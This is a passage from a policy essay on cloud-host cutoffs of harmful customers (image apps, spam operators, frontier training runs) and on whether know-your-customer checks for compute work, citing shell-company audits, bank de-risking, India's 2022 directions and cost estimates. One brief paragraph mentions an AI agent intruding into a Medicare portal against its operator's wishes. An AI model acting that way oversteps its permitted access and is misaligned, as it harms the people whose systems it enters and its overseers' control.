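The image app is in much the same position as a spam site. It needs a few chips and a copy of an open-weight model, which its operator can download again. Losing one server might delay the operator by a day or two. Card companies, app stores and sign-in services, which many undressing sites use, probably have fewer substitutes than the host.

The company in the training-run case needs 30,000 closely connected chips for 100 days. Few suppliers could have that many available quickly, and most would notice a customer that asked for them. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $1.44 million a day, so a host that stops it on day 60 interrupts work that has already cost about $86 million.

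If a host cuts off a company partway through training a model, the company's loss depends on whether it has a copy of the half-trained model elsewhere. If it does, it loses only the time it needs to find new machines, but if the only copy is on the host's disks and the host withholds it, the company must start again. A rule on suspending training runs should therefore specify who may keep or retrieve the model, which could matter more than the suspension itself.

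Figures for the whole cloud market are a poor guide to how easily a developer could switch hosts. Parler said in its complaint against Amazon that Amazon had a third of that market, yet Parler found another host within seven weeks. A better guide is how many companies have enough linked chips available and would rent them to the developer.

Foreign data centres make that number larger. American export controls have shifted Chinese demand from buying chips to renting them. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS, cites reports that China could have remote access to computing power equal to 670,000 H100s. That would raise its total supply of advanced AI compute by about 60% in 2026, which implies about 1.1 million H100s' worth from other sources. The rented computing power alone could support 22 simultaneous training runs of the size in the example.

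Concern about such arrangements led to the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on chips in foreign data centres. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

Customers can also switch between kinds of service. IAPS points out that the Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act covers only rented servers. A company cut off from those could train its model on a managed platform instead, perhaps from the same provider. IAPS wants the bill to cover such platforms too. The House version is already broader.

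The Medicare intrusion is different because the customer, OpenAI, did not want it to continue, and a cutoff works best against harm of that kind. If a host had cut off OpenAI's agent while it was inside the portal, OpenAI would have had no reason to move the agent to another cloud and let it resume.

### What a delay is worth

Even if most determined customers return, supporters of cutoffs can argue that the interruption was worthwhile. The image app produces no images while it is offline. McColo's disconnection prevented weeks of spam even though the spammers recovered. Delaying a training run by three months gives a security agency more time to find out who owns the company, and everyone else more time to prepare for what the model can do. Moving also costs money, which may drive out operators who were barely making a profit.

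This is a strong argument, but the size of the benefit depends on how quickly the next supplier acts. If the image app needs two days to move and then stays online for 20 days before its new host responds to complaints, it is offline about 9% of the time. If each new host responds in two days instead, that rises to 50%. Hosts could respond faster by sharing evidence about customers they have expelled, although a shared list would also spread one host's mistakes to all the others. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues similarly suggest acting against several sites at once.

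When a host cuts off an app, some of its users will move to a rival, as Parler's did, so the harm falls by less than the time offline suggests. If the customer moves to a host that ignores the police, investigators also lose a source of information. The original host can limit that loss by preserving its records before it suspends the account.

### Lawful users and the power to disconnect

The benefit of a delay also has to outweigh the harm to people who did nothing wrong. Parler said it had 15 million accounts and admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts. Even if each post came from a different account, fewer than 0.2% of accounts were responsible, and Amazon's decision cut off the rest as well.

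A business whose server is suspended can lose its data as well as its access. After the Dutch raid, the new brand told customers that the data on their servers was gone and could not be recovered. Nesterenko argued that closing a legitimate company "will harm many people who have done nothing wrong". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but customers can lose their data whether or not he is innocent.

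The law gave Parler little protection. Parler argued that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach, but the judge noted that another clause let Amazon suspend or terminate service immediately. Parler could not rely on the First Amendment because Amazon is a private company. It said the suspension threatened it with "extinction". The judge still refused to order Amazon to restore service while the case continued, partly because Parler conceded that money could compensate for much of the damage.

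Amazon had good grounds for its complaint, since Parler did not deny that some posts broke the rules. But the same contract would have let Amazon act just as quickly on weaker evidence. Parler could go to court only after it was offline, and a customer with less money might not have sued at all.

Advance notice would be fairer, but it gives a dishonest customer time to move, as the leak about Stark did. A host could instead restrict a suspected customer's machines before giving notice, keep the files intact, and offer a prompt review by someone who did not make the original decision. An innocent business would then face a short outage instead of losing its data. If a customer's lawful users greatly outnumber the harmful ones, the host should normally give notice first, unless someone is in immediate danger.

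### What to measure after a cutoff

Researchers could test whether cutoffs work against image apps by tracking the harm after a suspension, including on other sites. Suppose a group of hosts has decided to suspend 20 apps but has enough staff to investigate and suspend only ten a month. It could choose the first ten at random and compare them with the ten still waiting. Some apps would have to wait anyway, so choosing at random would not by itself prolong the harm.

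Comparing visits to the two groups would overstate the effect of suspension if users switch to the remaining apps. Suppose each app has 100,000 visits a month, and half of the visits to the ten suspended apps move to the ten that remain. The suspended apps fall to zero and the others rise to 150,000 each. The groups then differ by 150,000 visits per app, although each suspension eliminated only 50,000. To account for this, the researchers should follow a panel of users across all such apps, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did with Parler. They should also record how long each operator was offline, whether it returned under another name, and how many new victims came forward.

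The study should last at least six months, because two weeks of data would have made the McColo shutdown look far more successful than it was. If the panel's total use returned to normal within a few weeks, hosts would have little reason to suspend single apps when that would cause much collateral damage. If total use was still a third lower after six months, the case for suspension would be much stronger.

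Hosts stop large training runs too rarely for an experiment of this kind. After each stoppage, a regulator could instead ask other large hosts whether a customer with the same owners had ordered similar capacity, and how many days later. The regulator could confirm that a run had resumed, but could seldom be sure that it had ended for good, because hosts in uncooperative countries would not answer.

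## Whether identity checks find the customers they are meant to find

A host can keep an expelled customer from returning under a new name only if it can find out who is behind the new account. Know-your-customer rules depend on this ability. They are meant to stop dangerous customers from getting machines, and to leave a record that leads investigators to the right person if something goes wrong. Banks and company agents have worked under similar rules for decades, and India has applied them to cloud providers, so there is some experience by which to judge such rules.

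### Shopping for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business but can hold bank accounts and property, so it is useful to someone who wants to hide. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, requires agents who sell such companies to find out who will really own them. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents do this, and *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds of that experiment.

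In the first round (2010–11), the researchers posed as consultants and sent 7,146 emails to almost 3,800 agents in more than 170 jurisdictions. Each email gave ordinary reasons for wanting a company, such as lower taxes and confidentiality, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the agent needed. The researchers randomly varied the customer's nationality and other signs of risk. They repeated the test in 2020–21 with about 5,400 emails.

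| Agent's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the customer | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Required a certified copy of photo identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Required an uncertified copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Required no identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

In the first round, 22% of the replies came from agents who required no identification at all. Excluding refusals, the share rises to 30%, or 616 of the 2,034 offers to form a company. In the United States, it was 274 of 336, about four in five.

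To get an untraceable company, a customer would have had to approach more than 25 agents in offshore financial centres but only about ten in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Allred, Findley and colleagues likewise found in *Anonymous shell companies* that firms in OECD countries complied less often, although those countries had done much to write the rules.

The most worrying result for cloud hosts is that agents hardly reacted to risk. *Global Shell Games*, the original paper, describes how the researchers posed as would-be money launderers, corrupt officials and terrorist financiers as well as harmless customers. Findley and colleagues report that agents refused high-risk and low-risk customers at nearly the same rate. An agent who asks every customer for a passport and then accepts anyone who sends one creates a useful record but does not screen customers.

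The apparent decline over the decade may not be real, because the researchers found the agents through Google and the two rounds covered different groups of them. The researchers also recorded only what agents asked for. An agent who demanded a passport might still have accepted a forged one, in which case the checks were weaker than the table suggests.

Legal rules seemed to make some difference. In 2010, agents in places with stricter rules on paper tended to comply more, though the rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance. But the many new laws on company ownership over the following decade brought no visible improvement. Several countries set up public registers in which companies declare their owners. The British register did not verify these declarations, and one entry named a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

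### What banks catch and whom they drop

In a related experiment, Findley and colleagues found that banks were also largely insensitive to risk when shell companies asked for accounts, even though banks have more staff and closer supervision than company agents. They also quote David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, who said in 2019 that the preventive measures FATF expected of banks had a "100% failure rate", because compliance so often became box-ticking.

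The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seize or freeze well under 1%, probably about 0.2%, of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. This is weak evidence of how well identity checks work. Nobody can count laundered money directly, so the total is a rough guess. The percentage also depends on what police and courts do with banks' reports, and it leaves out criminals who avoided banks because of the checks. Still, even if the true percentage were ten times higher, governments would miss most of the money.

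Banks also respond to the rules by dropping whole groups of customers. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies. One of them, Dahabshiil, which Somalis abroad used to send money to their families, won a temporary injunction. In a 2018 report, GAO estimated from a survey that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border limited or refused accounts for types of customers they considered high-risk, because those customers attracted closer scrutiny from regulators. Refusing a whole category of customers may keep out some criminals, but it doesn't show the bank which customers they were.

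Something similar has begun in AI computing. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, about neoclouds, which are smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Firms that sell Nvidia chips have reportedly told neoclouds they will not supply them if any of the capacity goes to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department's November rule applies only above about 760 H100s, so a Chinese carmaker that wants 50 chips needs no licence under that rule, but may still be unable to find a host.

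### India's directions of 2022

India has already required cloud providers to check their customers' identities. On 28 April 2022, its Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), a government cybersecurity agency, issued directions to cloud companies, data centres, firms that rent out virtual servers, and virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt users' traffic and hide their internet addresses. According to Global Voices' *India pushes for storage of private data using technology built for anonymity* (2022), these providers had to keep a wide range of customer data for five years and report security incidents within six hours.

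The customer data included real names, contact details and assigned IP addresses, according to The Hacker News' *ExpressVPN removes servers in India* (2022). Providers also had to record who owned the customer and why it wanted the service. The Internet Society (2022) adds that organisations had to keep logs of their computer systems in India for 180 days and set their clocks by approved time sources, which helps investigators match records from different companies. The directions had no compute threshold, so they applied even to someone renting one small server.

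Three VPN companies, ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark, decided in June to remove their servers from India. Lele (2022) reports in *Cert-In extends deadline for VPN cybersecurity norms till Sept 25* that CERT-In then moved the deadline for VPN and cloud services from late June to 25 September. ExpressVPN's customers could still get an Indian IP address from machines in Singapore and Britain, but the Indian authorities lost whatever access they had to the machines that provided the service.

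The VPN companies' withdrawals from India are a poor guide to what large AI hosts would do. VPN companies had an unusually strong reason to leave, because they sell privacy and can move a few servers cheaply. A cloud host can record its customers' names without ruining its product, and a data centre full of AI chips is hard to move. Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept their data centres in India.

Evidence of a benefit is harder to find. CERT-In does not appear to have published how many offenders the records helped to identify, or whether attacks from Indian servers became less common, though after four years it should have enough cases to assess both.

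### Ten dangerous customers among 100,000

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when dangerous customers are rare. Suppose a host has 100,000 customers, of whom ten are dangerous. Its check flags 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will catch eight dangerous customers and flag about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be correct.

If the host refuses everyone it flags, it turns away about 125 lawful customers for each dangerous one. If its staff investigate the flags instead, they will see so many false alarms that they may dismiss the correct flags too. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.008%, or one lawful customer in 12,500.

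The assumption that the check catches 80% of dangerous customers is also generous. If hosts considered risk as little as the company agents did, they would flag dangerous customers about as rarely as innocent ones. If they flagged 1%, the check would most likely catch none of the ten dangerous customers.

A high compute threshold can change this. Suppose only 50 of the customers use enough computing power to exceed it.

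| Customers checked | Dangerous customers among them | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 50 largest, if danger is unrelated to size | 0.005 on average | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 50 largest, if they include half the dangerous customers | 5 | 4 | 0.45 | 90% |
| The same, with a false-alarm rate of 10% | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 47% |

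Any threshold reduces the number of false alarms, because the host checks fewer customers. But it makes each flag more reliable only if large customers are more likely to be dangerous than small ones, which is plausible for frontier training runs but not for nudify apps.

Large customers often have complicated ownership and place unusual orders, which a check may wrongly flag as signs of danger. The last row allows for this. Even then the host has only eight or nine flags, so it can investigate each one properly, but it never examines the five dangerous customers below the threshold.

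### What the checks would cost

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that its proposed identity and reporting rules would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because officials did not know how many companies resell cloud services. They assumed that between 25 and 1,837 firms would be affected. The higher number included every telecommunications reseller in the country, although the department thought most of them would not be affected.

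Each firm would open 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year that needed checking, and each check would take an employee about 20 minutes, at a cost of $39. The low estimate implies only 2,000 checks a year across the main American providers, which is hard to believe of an industry that includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized companies, thought the department had badly underestimated the work, partly because a host must check every customer to find the foreign ones. It cited a survey of banks in which each customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. At those prices, the 1.8 million checks in the department's high estimate would cost roughly $0.9 billion to $8.3 billion a year.

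That comparison probably overstates the cost for an ordinary cloud account. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks and benefits if their current reviews look slow and expensive. A bank that takes on a multinational company also has far more to investigate than a host whose customer wants a $20 server.

The dispute hardly matters if the threshold is high. Reviewing 50 customers at $4,500 each would cost $225,000, while the company in the training-run case would spend $144 million on computing power alone.

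The coalition's objection about benefits is harder to answer. Commerce did not estimate the benefits because it lacked the data. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications concluded in 2023 that checking foreign customers' identities "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse of American infrastructure. The committee's members come largely from telecommunications and technology companies, which would have to pay for the checks. But the experiments with company agents and banks give its doubts some independent support.

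Other organisations were also sceptical. ITIF endorsed the department's goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but considered the proposed measures ineffective. In *IST submits comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology saw more promise in another part of the proposal, which would exempt hosts from the identity checks if they ran an approved programme to deter abuse. Such a programme might look at what customers do after they sign up, which identity documents cannot predict.

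The International Center for Law & Economics made the best economic case for checks in its comments on an earlier version of the plan. Hosts profit from anonymous accounts and may not bear the harm those accounts do to others, so without a legal duty they may check too little. This is a good reason to require some precaution, but the case for identity checks in particular depends on whether they work.

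### Passports and customer records

An identity rule would also require hosts to collect sensitive information about people who have done nothing wrong. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties organisation, pointed out that a driver's licence does not prove American citizenship or permanent residence, since foreign visitors can get one. Hosts would therefore tend to ask for passports or residence cards, and many would keep copies to show auditors. The centre was especially concerned about journalists and dissidents, and wanted hosts to destroy the documents soon after checking them.

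Hosts would also have to keep foreign customers' records until two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. These records would attract the kind of hackers the proposal was meant to stop. In the base-rate example, the host would hold records on 99,990 harmless customers to flag eight dangerous ones. A high threshold would reduce this risk too, because the host would need records for only 50 customers, nearly all of them companies.

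The centre also argued that the duty to report AI training to the government would force many hosts to break the Stored Communications Act, which generally requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant for a cloud provider's customer records. The objection applies to the reports, not to the identity checks. Congress could create an exception to the Act, but the Commerce Department could not do so by regulation.

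### Resellers, hidden owners and Nvidia's customer lists

A host usually checks the company that signs its contract, which may be a reseller rather than the customer using the machines. The U.S. Department of Commerce could not estimate how many foreign resellers American hosts had, because the hosts treat that information as confidential. Since resellers would have run their own checks, how well the checks worked would have depended on the least careful reseller.

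Hosts would also have to take customers' word for much of what the government wanted to know, and customers with something to hide are the least likely to answer honestly. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected hosts to rely on customers to report how they tested their models for dangers and whether hackers had ever breached their systems.

*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that in late 2026 Nvidia began requiring the neoclouds it supplies to name their customers, and state how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it verifies the names or shares them with the government.

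Nvidia has commercial reasons to want such lists. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* mentions growing questions about a possible glut of AI chips next year, and a list of actual customers would help Nvidia judge which orders reflect real demand. Nvidia also backs some neoclouds financially, with potential commitments of up to $32 billion according to Faisal, and it could use the lists to see who buys from those neoclouds' competitors. A public rule could limit how Nvidia uses this information and let a rejected neocloud appeal, while a private sales condition offers either protection only if the contract provides it.

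The lists also can't be better than the neoclouds' own checks. If the company in the training-run case rented from a neocloud, Nvidia might receive that company's name but not its owner's.

A host's failure to discover a customer's real owner is itself useful information. If the order is worth $144 million, the host can reasonably refuse to supply the machines until the customer documents its ownership, since any lawful business of that size can afford to do so. The same demand would be excessive for a small customer, who may have an unusual company structure or lack the right papers for innocent reasons.

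A compute threshold also depends on good ownership checks, because a host has to know which customers share an owner before it can add up their compute use.

### Test customers and audits

A regulator could test cloud hosts using the company-formation experiment as a model. It would arrange the test with the hosts in advance, without telling the employees who open accounts which applicants were real. Some test customers would have warning signs, such as an owner whom nobody can identify, and others would be ordinary businesses from many countries. Researchers would assign these profiles at random and record whether the host asked for identification, verified it and found the owner, and whether it accepted, refused or reported the customer.

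The most important result would be the difference in refusal rates between suspicious and ordinary applicants. A host that refuses 10% of each group is turning people away without singling out the suspicious ones. Researchers would need about 200 applications in each group to reliably detect a difference between refusal rates of 10% and 20%. The ordinary applications would also show whether hosts were rejecting lawful customers from particular countries.

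Nobody could place hundreds of convincing test orders for 30,000 chips, so an independent auditor could check the largest customers by investigating each account from scratch and comparing the owner it finds with the one in the host's records. A host with 50 such customers could have all of them audited, and a sample would be enough for smaller accounts. If the auditor re-examined 300 of these, chosen at random, and found no wrong owners, the error rate among all the smaller accounts would probably be below 1%.

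A separate study would have to measure whether the records help after a crime or injury. Researchers could take accounts that hosts had closed for confirmed abuse and count how often the recorded identity led police or an injured person to a real person, comparing accounts opened before and after the rule took effect. CERT-In could start with the Indian records. If most of those records led to a real person, identity checks could be worth having even if they rarely prevented abuse, because the woman in the image-app case needs a name before she can sue.
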